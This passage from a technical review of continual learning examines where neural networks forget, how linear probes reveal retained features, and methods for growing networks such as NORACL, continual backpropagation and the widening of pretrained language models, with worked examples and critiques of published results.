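Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?*, tracked how much the weights of image classifiers changed between tasks. When new classes arrived, the output layer changed more than the other layers, which supports the focus on deep layers. But among the convolutional layers, which detect patterns across the image, those closest to the input changed most. The running averages some networks use to rescale activations changed even more than the output layer.

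Zhao and colleagues argued that freezing early layers in the 2020 tests did little harm because the output layer and many of the rescaling parameters could still learn. The rescaling parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because the VGG network in those tests had none. The two studies also measured different things. A layer's weights can change without much effect on its representations, and a large change does not prove that the layer caused the forgetting.

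Which layers change most also depends on how the data changes. In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the classes the same but changed the style of the images, and the layer nearest the input changed at least as much as the output layer. The switch from dolphins to whales in the 2020 test was milder for early layers because both sets contained ordinary photographs.

### Knowledge that the output no longer reaches

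A network can give wrong answers even though its features still contain the right information. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to recognise the old classes from the activations of a network that had forgotten them:

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
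| Linear probe after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The probe, which used activations from the whole network, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Results from untrained networks were poor, so the large number of activations alone does not explain the recovery. The probe relied more on the early layers after forgetting than before.

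In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) probed only the last layer of features. Replaying a small number of old images kept these features useful, but the output layer needed far more to keep using them correctly. Pretrained networks lost almost none of the information in their features even with very little replay.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a similar gap in language models. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

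To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It still got about 96% right at the end of the second task, although the retraining data did not contain those answers. They call this spurious forgetting, because the model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the task.

One study traced the loss to the early layers, where changes in the representations seemed to begin before spreading upwards. Freezing the early layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, with almost no loss on the new ones. Replaying 20% of the old data gave 77% accuracy on the old questions. The main comparison froze layers only from the bottom up, so it does not show whether freezing the same number of later layers would have worked as well.

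This result differs from the image experiments on where forgetting starts, but in both cases early layers could often stay frozen with little harm to new learning. Too much freezing can reduce performance, however. When a language model was taught new facts in an unfamiliar format, freezing one layer after the first task raised the score from 62% to 71%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

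### How old facts disappear and return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that old facts can return without replay. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, with a different set of answers for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers came only from the second set. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

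The collapse happened because training shifted the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The differences between these representations survived, and subtracting the shared shift from the outputs removed the collapse entirely. The slow decline remained, because training also changed each fact's representation separately.

In a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this step, the old facts recovered on their own when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when the model learned which companies make real products. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. The edit covered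 every block of layers, so these results do not tie forgetting to the early ones in particular.

Even facts that the model could still recover may later be lost. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and French and continued training it on English alone. Within 100 steps it had almost stopped producing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model could relearn French immediately until those representations deteriorated, after which relearning was much harder. In experiments with an artificial grammar, cutting the learning rate to a tenth delayed the loss of old outputs about tenfold and the loss of representations about a hundredfold.

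The output layer can also be the main source of forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models while training them on Korean text. Freezing the output weights that received the weakest training signals, mostly those for tokens rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, without reducing new learning. Freezing the corresponding input weights had almost no effect. When the new data was English instructions, which used familiar vocabulary, more of the forgetting came from the inner layers.

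### When to add units to deep layers

Deep layers are a good place for new units when the new classes share basic patterns with the old inputs but need new combinations of them, as with new digits or letters in the same kind of image. The early layers can then stay frozen while the new units learn those combinations, provided the new units respond only weakly to old inputs.

Early layers are a better place than deep layers to add new units if the inputs have changed, for example from photographs to drawings, and the old network cannot detect the patterns that matter. If the old features still work and the forgetting comes only from the output layer, adding deep units does not address the cause. Retraining the output layer on a few old examples, or protecting its weights during training, is a more direct remedy.

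If some labelled old examples are available, linear probes can help show whether a network has lost old features or lacks new ones. If probes on the existing features do well on both old and new classes, the network already has the features it needs. If they do well only on the old classes, it lacks features for the new ones, and comparing probes at different layers can suggest where to add units. If they do badly on old classes that the network once knew, it has lost the features for those classes, and new units cannot restore them without old data or a saved copy of the earlier weights.

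## Deciding when and where to grow, 2022 to 2026

Linear probes can show where a network lacks features, but they need labelled examples of the old classes. Many methods for growing networks, including neurogenesis deep learning and dynamically expandable networks, instead add units when errors stay above a threshold set by hand.

A high error can also mean that training has gone badly or stopped too soon. In the two-weight example, the answer for B starts at 0.5 and should be 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.45. A rule that adds a unit whenever the error is above a small threshold would then enlarge the network, although further training of the existing weights would bring the answer to 0. Raghunathan and colleagues criticise error-based rules for this reason. The error can level off because a layer has run out of features or because training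 has temporarily slowed, and one cannot tell which from the error alone.

### Counting independent units

Maile, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *When, where, and how to add new neurons to ANNs*, looked for a signal inside the layers. They pass n inputs through the network and record the activations of a layer's M units in a table H, with one row per unit and one column per input. The effective dimension is the share of units that carry independent activity:

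φ = (number of singular values of H/√n above ε) / M

Singular values measure how much of the activity lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If one unit's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, at least one singular value is zero. The small threshold ε keeps tiny differences from counting.

Suppose a layer has three units and receives four inputs. The first unit's activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), the second's are (0, 1, 0, 1) and the third's are (1, 1, 1, 1). The third unit is redundant because its activations are the sum of the other two units' activations. The singular values are 1.22, 0.71 and 0, and the effective dimension is 2/3. If the third unit's activations were (1, 1, 0, 0), no unit's activations would be a linear combination of the others'. The singular values would then be 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38, and the effective dimension would be 1.

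Maile and colleagues add units to a layer when its effective dimension is high, because few of its existing units are redundant. When it is low, they wait, since further training may make the redundant units differ. Their rule compares the current value, φ, with the value at the start of training, φ₀, and adds this many units, rounded down:

M(φ − γφ₀)

Here γ is a number close to 1. (The printed formula takes the smaller of this result and zero, which would never add a unit, so "smaller" must be a misprint for "larger".) If the new units are redundant, φ falls and growth pauses.

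The measure needs no labels and does not depend on the error, but it counts independent features whether or not they are useful. It also depends on scale, since doubling every activation doubles every singular value, which can lift some of them above ε without making the units any more different.

In tests on handwritten digits, several versions that grew on a preset schedule did better than a network that had the same final layout from the start. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one version beat a fixed network with more than twice as many parameters. However, the rule did not always stop growth by itself. Some networks expanded to the largest size allowed, and Maile and colleagues needed to set a maximum width for each layer. Each network learned only one task, so these experiments did not test forgetting.

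### How NORACL decides

In April 2026, Raghunathan and colleagues applied effective dimension to a series of tasks in a method called NORACL. The tasks share the same outputs, the network receives no task label, and the old data are unavailable. The network starts small. After each pass through the current task's data, the method applies two tests to every hidden layer:

1. The layer's effective dimension must be more than 0.9 times its value at the end of the previous task.
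2. At least 75% of the layer's weights must be more important for the current task than a running average from earlier tasks. The method estimates importance with the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

If a layer passes both tests, it grows, and then no layer can grow again for three passes. The number of new units comes from the formula of Maile and colleagues, with the value from the end of the previous task as φ₀. Suppose a layer has 32 units, and its effective dimension was 30/32 after the previous task and is now 31/32. The number of new units is:

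32 × (31/32 − 0.9 × 30/32) = 31 − 27 = 4

If the result is between 0 and 1, the layer gains one unit.

The first test is easy to pass. The layer would still have qualified for three new units if its effective dimension had stayed at 30/32, so the second test has to limit growth.

But the second test measures how much the new task relies on the weights, which is only indirect evidence that old tasks need them. Common estimates of a weight's importance use error gradients, which tend to be large when a network fits its data badly. If NORACL estimates importance this way, the second test has some of the same ambiguity as an error threshold.

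New units start with random incoming weight vectors that are orthogonal to one another. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so adding the units doesn't change the network's output. All the weights then train on the new task, while the elastic weight consolidation penalty limits changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks. New weights have an importance of zero, so the penalty doesn't restrict them until the task ends.

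### What the theorem protects

Raghunathan and colleagues studied the simple problem of learning one random pattern after another. Their network has a single hidden layer with fixed random incoming weights, so only the output weights learn. The researchers proved that learning a new pattern leaves every old output weight unchanged, because the new units' output weights make the whole correction.

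The proof assumes that every new pattern triggers growth, that the hidden units' activations are independent, and that training finds the exact minimum of the error plus the penalty. It also treats the penalty on new weights as vanishingly small. Suppose an old and a new hidden unit both have an activation of 1, and the network's output has to rise by 1. With a penalty strength of 1 on the old unit's output weight and 0.01 on the new unit's, the best solution raises the old weight by about 0.01 and the new weight by about 0.98. The change in the old weight shrinks to zero as the penalty on the new weight does.

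This protects the old weights, but the new units can still interfere. Their incoming weights are random, so they can also respond to old patterns and spoil the old answers, as the unit that computed x₁ did in the two-weight example.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on digits with scrambled pixels and then removed the units added during one task. Accuracy fell most on the task that had prompted the growth. It barely changed or rose slightly on earlier tasks, so the added units had interfered very little with earlier learning. Later tasks also relied on these units, but progressively less.

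The proof also implies that the hidden layer grows linearly with the number of tasks, t:

M(t) ≈ M(0) + (1 − γ)t

With γ = 0.9, the layer would gain one new unit for every ten tasks, but the theorem requires at least one per task, and the algorithm rounds fractions up to one. After 100 tasks, the layer would therefore have gained about 100 units instead of ten.

### Results against fixed networks

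The main experiments compared NORACL with fixed networks that used the same kind of penalty on old weights. The digit networks below had two hidden layers. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Test | NORACL, parameters | NORACL, accuracy | Fixed network, parameters | Fixed network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 49,200 | 79.4 ± 0.7% | 54,900 | 73.3 ± 1.8% |
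| Rotated MNIST, 5 tasks | 42,900 | 74.9 ± 1.7% | 54,900 | 75.2 ± 0.8% |
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 23,300 | 73.9 ± 2.5% | 54,900 | 72.5 ± 1.8% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 105,000 | 86.3 ± 1.1% | 111,000 | 85.4 ± 0.8% |

Permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels differently for each task, is the only test in which growth clearly won. In the other three, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Each task in the two split tests has only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A fixed network with just 12,900 parameters reached 72.1% on Split MNIST, which leaves little for extra units to improve.

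On CIFAR-10, a frozen, pretrained image classifier turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and only the small network that received these numbers could learn or grow. Enlarging a fixed version of this network from 82,200 to 1.5 million parameters again made almost no difference, leaving accuracy at about 85%. The fixed network in the table had the largest layer widths that NORACL reached, so a larger final size does not explain NORACL's 0.9-point lead.

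A longer test used 50 versions of Permuted MNIST. NORACL started with 32 units in each of its two hidden layers and ended with at most about 75 and 32. A fixed-size network with 75 and 32 units did better at first but fell behind before the tenth task. The early tasks had used all its units, so the penalty increasingly restricted them, whereas NORACL kept adding units that were free to change.

This suggests that the timing of new units matters as well as their number. The same benefit might come from a fixed network that kept some units in reserve, as Draelos and colleagues had suggested in 2016, but Raghunathan and colleagues did not test one.

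NORACL's average accuracy after the 50 tasks was only about 48%. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that a large fixed network would probably have done better if someone had known the number of tasks in advance. The practical case for NORACL is therefore strongest when the number of tasks is unpredictable and a large network would require too many resources.

The networks were also very small, and wider networks tend to forget less. The infinitefaculty blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that research on learning in sequence often got scale wrong by concentrating on small models. Raghunathan and colleagues chose small networks because these run out of adaptable weights sooner, and they expect the same problem to take longer to appear in large ones. Their method has so far worked only in fully connected layers, so its value for large modern networks is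 unknown.

### Which parts of the rule matter

Raghunathan and colleagues also replaced NORACL's two tests with simpler rules for growth:

| Rule for growth | Permuted MNIST, parameters | Permuted MNIST, accuracy | Rotated MNIST, accuracy | Split MNIST, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 49,200 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Effective dimension only | 356,800 | 81.2% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Importance only | 46,300 | 74.2% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
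| Performance stops improving | 42,200 | 74.4% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| Growth at a few preset tasks | 93,300 | 77.5% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| Same number of units for every task | 75,600 | 53.8% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

Without the importance test, the network for Permuted MNIST became seven times as large and gained less than two points. The version that grew whenever performance on the current task stopped improving scored five points lower than NORACL, but it also ended with fewer parameters, which may explain part of the gap. It still slightly outscored the fixed network with 54,900 parameters. In these experiments, the error was a useful signal for growth but a worse one than NORACL's two tests. Adding the same number of units for every task gave the worst results, even though its networks were larger than NORACL's on all three benchmarks.

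The starting weights of new units also affected accuracy. When both the incoming and outgoing weights started at zero, the units could not learn, and accuracy on Permuted MNIST fell to 63.0%. NORACL's higher score therefore depended on what its new units learned. Two standard methods of randomly setting the incoming weights gave about 76%, with roughly 64,000 parameters.

Another version set the new units' incoming weights at right angles to those of the old units, as Wiskott and colleagues had done in their model of the hippocampus. It reached 78.1% with 58,000 parameters. On Split MNIST, however, layers ran out of such directions in four of the five runs.

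NORACL can be used without knowing the number of tasks in advance, but it still needs tuning. Requiring 90% of a layer's weights to be important, instead of 75%, cut accuracy on Permuted MNIST to 68.0 ± 5.0%. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same growth settings for all three digit tests but changed two of those settings for CIFAR-10. They also used a penalty ten times as strong for Split MNIST as for Permuted MNIST. The growth rule took only 5.3% of the running time in the test that triggered the most growth.

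### Where the new units went

The same growth rule enlarged different layers in different tests. On Permuted MNIST, the first hidden layer grew from about 32 to about 60 units, while the second stayed the same size. Each task scrambles the pixels differently, so the first layer needs new combinations of pixels, but the second can reuse much of what it has learned. On Split MNIST, where all the tasks use ordinary digits, the second layer reached about 36 units and the first only about 23. Both layers grew on Rotated MNIST, to about 44 and 37 units.

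This fits the earlier evidence that the best layer to enlarge depends on what changes between tasks. Draelos and colleagues expected deep layers to need new units most often, which is true for split digits but not for scrambled ones. However, a network with only two hidden layers is a limited test of this expectation.

The network for Split MNIST had less than half as many parameters as the one for Permuted MNIST, partly because it added its units in the second layer, where each unit needs fewer weights. In a network with 60 units in the first layer and 32 in the second, another first-layer unit needs 816 weights, 784 from the pixels and 32 to the next layer. Another second-layer unit needs only 70, with 60 incoming and ten outgoing.

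### Renewing units instead of adding them

Resetting units that a network hardly uses can also give it fresh ones without making it larger. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind to counter loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. Unlike forgetting, this decline harms performance on new material, even after the network has trained on it.

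In one experiment, each task was to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the ordinary way did about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

In a separate experiment with scrambled digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead unit receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. The remaining activity also became less diverse, lowering its effective dimension, and the weights grew larger. Effective dimension can therefore help decide whether to renew units, if it is low, or add them, if it is high.

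Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues proposed, trains every weight by gradient descent as usual. It also keeps a running score of each hidden unit's utility, u, and updates it after every input:

u_new = 0.99 u_old + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's activation, and the sum is over the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so it is a better candidate for replacement even though it is more active.

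The method occasionally resets the unit with the lowest utility. It draws new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, as NORACL does for added units. Because the new unit's utility also starts at zero, the method protects it from another reset for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units, Dohare and colleagues reset about one unit every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation kept networks learning well across thousands of ImageNet tasks. In a test that added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time, an ordinary network ended 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap.

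### Can renewal cure forgetting?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-author of the 2024 paper, told the Canadian AI institute Amii at the time of the paper that the method showed loss of plasticity could be solved. He made a broader claim in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the podcast's summary. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported his move to build AI that learns in real time.

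The 2024 experiments do not show that the method prevents forgetting. Dohare and colleagues distinguished loss of plasticity from forgetting, and in the CIFAR-100 test they kept training on the old classes to focus on plasticity. The method also does nothing to stop gradient descent from overwriting old learning.

Resetting units could make forgetting worse. After about 460 updates, a contribution to a unit's utility has decayed to less than 1% of its original size. If a unit responds only to 0s and the network now trains on 1s and 7s, the unit's utility falls and the method may reset it. Some models of the hippocampus that replaced old neurons had a similar weakness.

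Sutton's claim is more plausible if it refers to the general idea of searching for useful units and keeping them. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta describe resetting units as a form of search and note that search methods, such as those modelled on evolution, can avoid catastrophic forgetting. But continual backpropagation combines search with gradient descent, so it does not necessarily avoid it.

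Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, came closer to a remedy for both problems. Their method estimates how much the error would rise without each weight, and scales this to a utility U between 0 and 1. It then updates the weight by:

w_new = w_old − α(g + ξ)(1 − U)

Here α is the learning rate, g is the gradient and ξ is random noise. With α = 0.1, a gradient of 1 and no noise, a weight with U = 0 changes by 0.1, while one with U = 0.9 changes by 0.01. The factor 1 − U protects useful weights, and the noise keeps less useful ones adaptable. Elsayed and Mahmood also described a version in which utility limits the noise but not the gradient. They concluded that this version could help only with loss of plasticity, because training could still overwrite useful weights.

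Measuring utility can help against forgetting, but only if the method also uses the measurements to protect weights. Even then, the protection depends on recent data and can fade for weights that only an old task needs. One of Elsayed and Mahmood's main tests used handwritten characters whose labels changed from task to task, so the features remained useful throughout. They measured forgetting by whether accuracy on new tasks kept improving, which shows whether a network retains reusable features but not whether it can still produce the correct outputs for earlier tasks.

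A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks even when it remembers old ones. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained simulated agents to combine objects in a grid world and changed the set of tasks nine times. When the tasks were very diverse, the agents' success on new tasks levelled off, yet they kept improving on old tasks without practising them again. Preventing forgetting therefore does not necessarily preserve a network's ability to learn new tasks.

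Renewal keeps the network the same size, and resetting a dead unit erases nothing the network has learned. Once every unit is in use, however, each reset erases some of that learning, whereas growth can leave the old units in place. Raghunathan and colleagues did not compare NORACL with continual backpropagation, so it is unclear how much a network could gain by renewing its idle units before adding new ones.

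## Adding units to pretrained language models, 2023 to 2026

The networks that NORACL enlarged in its main tests had at most about 100,000 parameters. Language models have billions, and training one from scratch is expensive, so developers usually adapt an existing model. In fine-tuning, they train a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as translations or medical questions. Continued pretraining works the same way but uses billions of tokens of new text.

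Both can cause severe forgetting. LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, scores 46.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Meta trained the model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly computer code, to make CodeLLaMA-7B. This raised its score on a programming test from 13.1% to 33.5% but cut its MMLU score to 31.1%, according to the comparison in *LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024).

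### The two-layer block

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer represents each token as a list of h numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token's representation draw on the tokens before it. A two-layer block then processes each token separately:

block(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

The first matrix, W₁, turns the h numbers into p activations, one for each of the block's hidden units, where p is usually larger than h. The function f might set negative values to zero, and the second matrix, W₂, turns the p activations back into h numbers. (LLaMA's block has a third matrix, but the principle is the same.) Adding a hidden unit requires h incoming and h outgoing weights and doesn't change the size of anything outside the block.

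Each layer of a transformer language model adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. This makes it easy to insert a new layer without changing the model's output, because a layer that adds only zeros has no effect.

### New experts

The first attempts to grow language models added whole groups of units. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, used a mixture of experts, in which every other layer holds several two-layer blocks, called experts, side by side. A small gate scores the experts for each token, and only the two highest-scoring experts process it. The model can therefore gain experts without using more computation per token.

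The Lifelong-MoE model was trained on English web pages, then on text in other languages, and finally on online conversations. At each switch, it gained new experts that started as copies of old ones, because random starting weights worked badly. The old experts and their part of the gate stayed frozen. A penalty also discouraged the model from changing its predictions, much as in the learning without forgetting method. The largest version grew from 16 experts per layer to 28 and then 32.

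| Method | English questions, after English text | English questions, at the end | Translation, after other languages | Translation, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing experts | 33.7 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 19.2 |
| Fixed network, 25% replay | 25.2 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Fixed network, penalty on changing weights | 25.2 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

The growing model forgot proportionally less than the others but still lost 40% of its score on English questions. Its old experts were frozen, but the attention layers and the ordinary blocks between the expert layers were shared across all three kinds of text and kept training.

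The growing model was also much larger, ending with about 22 billion parameters, of which it used 1.9 billion for each token. The fixed networks in the table had 1.7 billion. A fixed mixture of experts scored 21.8 on English questions, slightly better than the growing one, but only 7.0 on translation.

Tests on small versions suggest that much of the benefit on English questions came from the penalty on changed predictions. With four experts throughout, the penalty alone raised the score from 5.9 to 7.0. Growing from four experts to 16, with neither the penalty nor freezing, gave 6.9. Growing to ten experts with both the penalty and freezing gave 7.1.

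### New layers

Wu and colleagues instead added whole layers to LLaMA2-7B. They inserted a copy of every fourth layer directly after it, which took the model from 32 layers to 40. In each copy, they set the last matrix of both the attention and feed-forward parts to zero, so that the new layer at first passed its input on unchanged. They then trained only the new layers, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics.

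The programming score rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, and the average over five general tests stayed at about 58%. CodeLLaMA averaged 47% on the same five tests, but it had trained on about six times as many new tokens, from a different dataset, so the new layers may not explain the whole difference.

A second experiment used legal text to compare several methods on the same data, including LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model. The legal test was to recognise unfair terms in online contracts.

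| Method | Average of five general tests | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new layers | 56.7% | 75.1% |
| New experts | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary further training | 55.0% | 70.6% |
| LoRA | 58.2% | 65.3% |

The original model averaged 58.3% on the general tests. Adding new layers taught the model the most law, and LoRA caused the least forgetting. The MMLU score of the model with eight new layers fell from 46.9% to 41.7%, although Wu and colleagues concluded that all the enlarged models kept their general abilities. Ordinary training, which changed every weight, lowered the score only slightly further, to 41.1%.

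The position of the new layers made a large difference. Placing all eight next to the input cut the general average to 29.4% and the legal score to 0.8%. Placing them all at the output end kept the general average at 56.2% but gave a legal score of only 61.0%. A later method, in *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), adds layers only in the half of the model nearer the input and removes some of the last layers. *ADEPT* (2025) criticises even spacing for ignoring where the model most needs capacity for the new subject.

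### Why frozen layers can still forget

A new layer in the middle of a model changes the input to every layer after it, so the outputs of those layers change even if their weights are frozen. *SCALE* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this while training a billion-parameter model on Korean text. With LLaMA Pro's method, the representations in the last layer changed abruptly after about 1,000 training steps and hardly recovered. The model also became much worse at predicting English.

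Their alternative widens every layer. If x holds the activations of the old units and u those of the new ones, the next layer computes:

old units: Wx + Vu

new units: Yx + Zu

W holds the original weights, which stay frozen, and V carries signals from new units to old ones. If V is zero in every layer, the old units' activations can't change, whatever the new units learn. V therefore has to stay frozen at zero throughout training. Progressive networks also let signals pass only from old units to new ones.

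Progressive networks also give each task its own output, whereas the old and new units here share one. The model adds the new units' scores for each possible next token to the old units' scores, so its answers can change even though the old units' activations stay the same.

Keeping V at zero also limits learning, because the old units can't use anything the new ones detect. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues let V train only in the upper layers. Forgetting rose steeply as they also let it train in lower layers, where changes pass through more of the model. This supports adding units to deep layers, at least when the new units feed into old ones.

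### Doubling the block

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, enlarged the two-layer block itself. They copied every hidden unit and halved all the outgoing weights, as Net2Net does when it copies a unit. In matrix form, W₁ becomes two copies of itself side by side, and W₂ becomes two half-strength copies stacked one above the other:

[f(xW₁) f(xW₁)] × [½W₂; ½W₂] = ½f(xW₁)W₂ + ½f(xW₁)W₂ = f(xW₁)W₂

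The enlarged block therefore initially produces exactly the same output as the old one. The method also works with more copies, but two copies gave the best balance of accuracy and size.

The default version then trains only the incoming and outgoing weights of the copies. A version for harder tasks, such as mathematics, trains the whole enlarged first matrix, including the incoming weights of the original units, and freezes the second. Adila and colleagues froze the second matrix because earlier research suggested that it stores much of a model's factual knowledge.

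They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: translating between English and French, judging whether one scientific statement follows from another (entailment), answering science questions, and solving mathematics problems. They measured what each copy retained with WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model chooses which of two words completes a sentence.

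Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment cut WinoGrande accuracy to nearly zero. The default growing version kept almost all its original accuracy and roughly matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks. On mathematics, the version that trained the whole first matrix did better than the default. The same pattern appeared in a Gemma model about four times as large.

### The collapse of ordinary fine-tuning

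A score near zero is surprising on a test with two possible answers, because a model guessing between them would get about half the questions right. The fine-tuned models had probably stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because they now answered every question in the format of their new task. This may be largely spurious forgetting, in which a model loses access to knowledge it still has, as Zheng and colleagues found in their experiments with invented biographies. Brief retraining on a few WinoGrande questions would show how much knowledge the models retained.

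The learning rate may also have made the collapse worse. Adila and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every method. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 for their added units but 0.00001 for ordinary training of all the weights. Marek and colleagues found that low rates reduce forgetting. A fairer test would use the best rate for each method.

### How much the copies can change

Training can still change the model's old answers when the original units are frozen, because those units supply only half of the block's old output. In the Net2Net example, a unit with an activation of 2 and its copy each contributed 0.6 to a total of 1.2. If training changes the copy's outgoing weight from 0.3 to −0.1, the total falls to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

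With the default version, one could recover the old model exactly by deleting the copies and doubling the halved weights, but this would also remove the new skill. To keep both the old model and the new skill, the user would have to switch between two versions of the model, which again requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

Another experiment by Adila and colleagues shows that a model can forget even when its original weights are frozen and the added layers have no effect at first. The weights of the added layers started at zero, and the WinoGrande score fell sharply as the number of added layers grew. Copies of trained units may do less damage because they already detect useful patterns and need to change less, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

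Accuracy on WinoGrande stayed within two percentage points of its original level in the default version of the method, but in the version for mathematics it declined gradually as the researchers enlarged more layers. Their conclusion that the method "completely eliminates catastrophic forgetting" is therefore too strong even for WinoGrande.

A model can also forget things that WinoGrande doesn't measure. In the legal experiment with LLaMA2-7B, adding eight layers lowered the WinoGrande score only from 74.0% to 72.4%, while the MMLU score fell by more than five points. Adila and colleagues would need to test factual knowledge, programming and other languages to support a general claim.

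Each model also learned only one new task. If the method doubled the width of the blocks for every task, they would be eight times as wide after three tasks, and the original units would supply only an eighth of their old output. Adding fewer copies each time would slow this growth, but the experiments do not show whether earlier skills would survive.

The tests do not establish whether the new units preserve the old skill. Adila and colleagues compared the growing model with a smaller one in which every weight could change. They did not test the original model with half of its hidden units frozen, which would show how much of the benefit comes from training fewer weights.

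### Which layers to enlarge

Doubling every block increases the model's parameters by about 60%, and the default version trains only the added parameters. Adila and colleagues found that enlarging only nine or ten layers worked as well as enlarging all of them and cut the trained parameters to about 30% of the original model's total.

To choose the layers, they first fine-tuned the whole model and picked the layers whose weights changed most. The smaller number of trained weights therefore doesn't account for the computation used in this preliminary run. A way to choose layers with less computation would make this reduction more useful.

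The layers that needed to change varied by task and were not always the deepest. During ordinary fine-tuning, the most complex weight changes were in early layers for entailment, in middle and late layers for translation, and across almost the whole model for mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics also kept improving as more layers grew, while on entailment growing more layers mainly helped early in training.

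The researchers enlarged only the two-layer blocks because adding units to the attention part worked less well. Enlarging both parts gave no further improvement.

### Changes inside the model

Adila and colleagues also compared the models' function vectors, which summarise how a model performs a task. The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. To find the most important heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the model failed, then restored the normal activity of one head at a time. The function vector is the sum of the average activities of the heads that did most to bring back the right answer.

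The similarity between two function vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For entailment, the similarity to the original model was 0.95 after growth and 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was smaller for translation, where the similarity was 0.76 after growth and 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning.

These figures support the claim that growth disturbs the model less. But for both tasks, only five of the ten most important heads remained in the top ten after growth, even though all attention weights were frozen. The two-layer blocks changed the heads' inputs, as added layers do in LLaMA Pro.

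### Low-rank adapters

LoRA is close to growth, though the model ends at its original size. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the output becomes:

xW + xAB

If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and A has 16 columns, A and B together have 32,000 weights, compared with a million in W. A and B work like 16 new units that pass on their weighted sums without applying the function f, so the user can add AB to W after training and remove the extra units.

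The evidence is mixed on how well LoRA preserves old performance. In the legal experiment by Wu and colleagues, LoRA had about as many trainable weights as the new layers and caused the least forgetting. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, which used a much smaller model, it caused more forgetting than ordinary training. The two groups also measured forgetting differently.

Adila and colleagues did not compare their method with LoRA or replay, though they suggested combining it with LoRA. Marek and colleagues cited the method as an example of growth but did not test it, so there is still no direct comparison between doubling the block and its main alternatives.

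### Sparse updates

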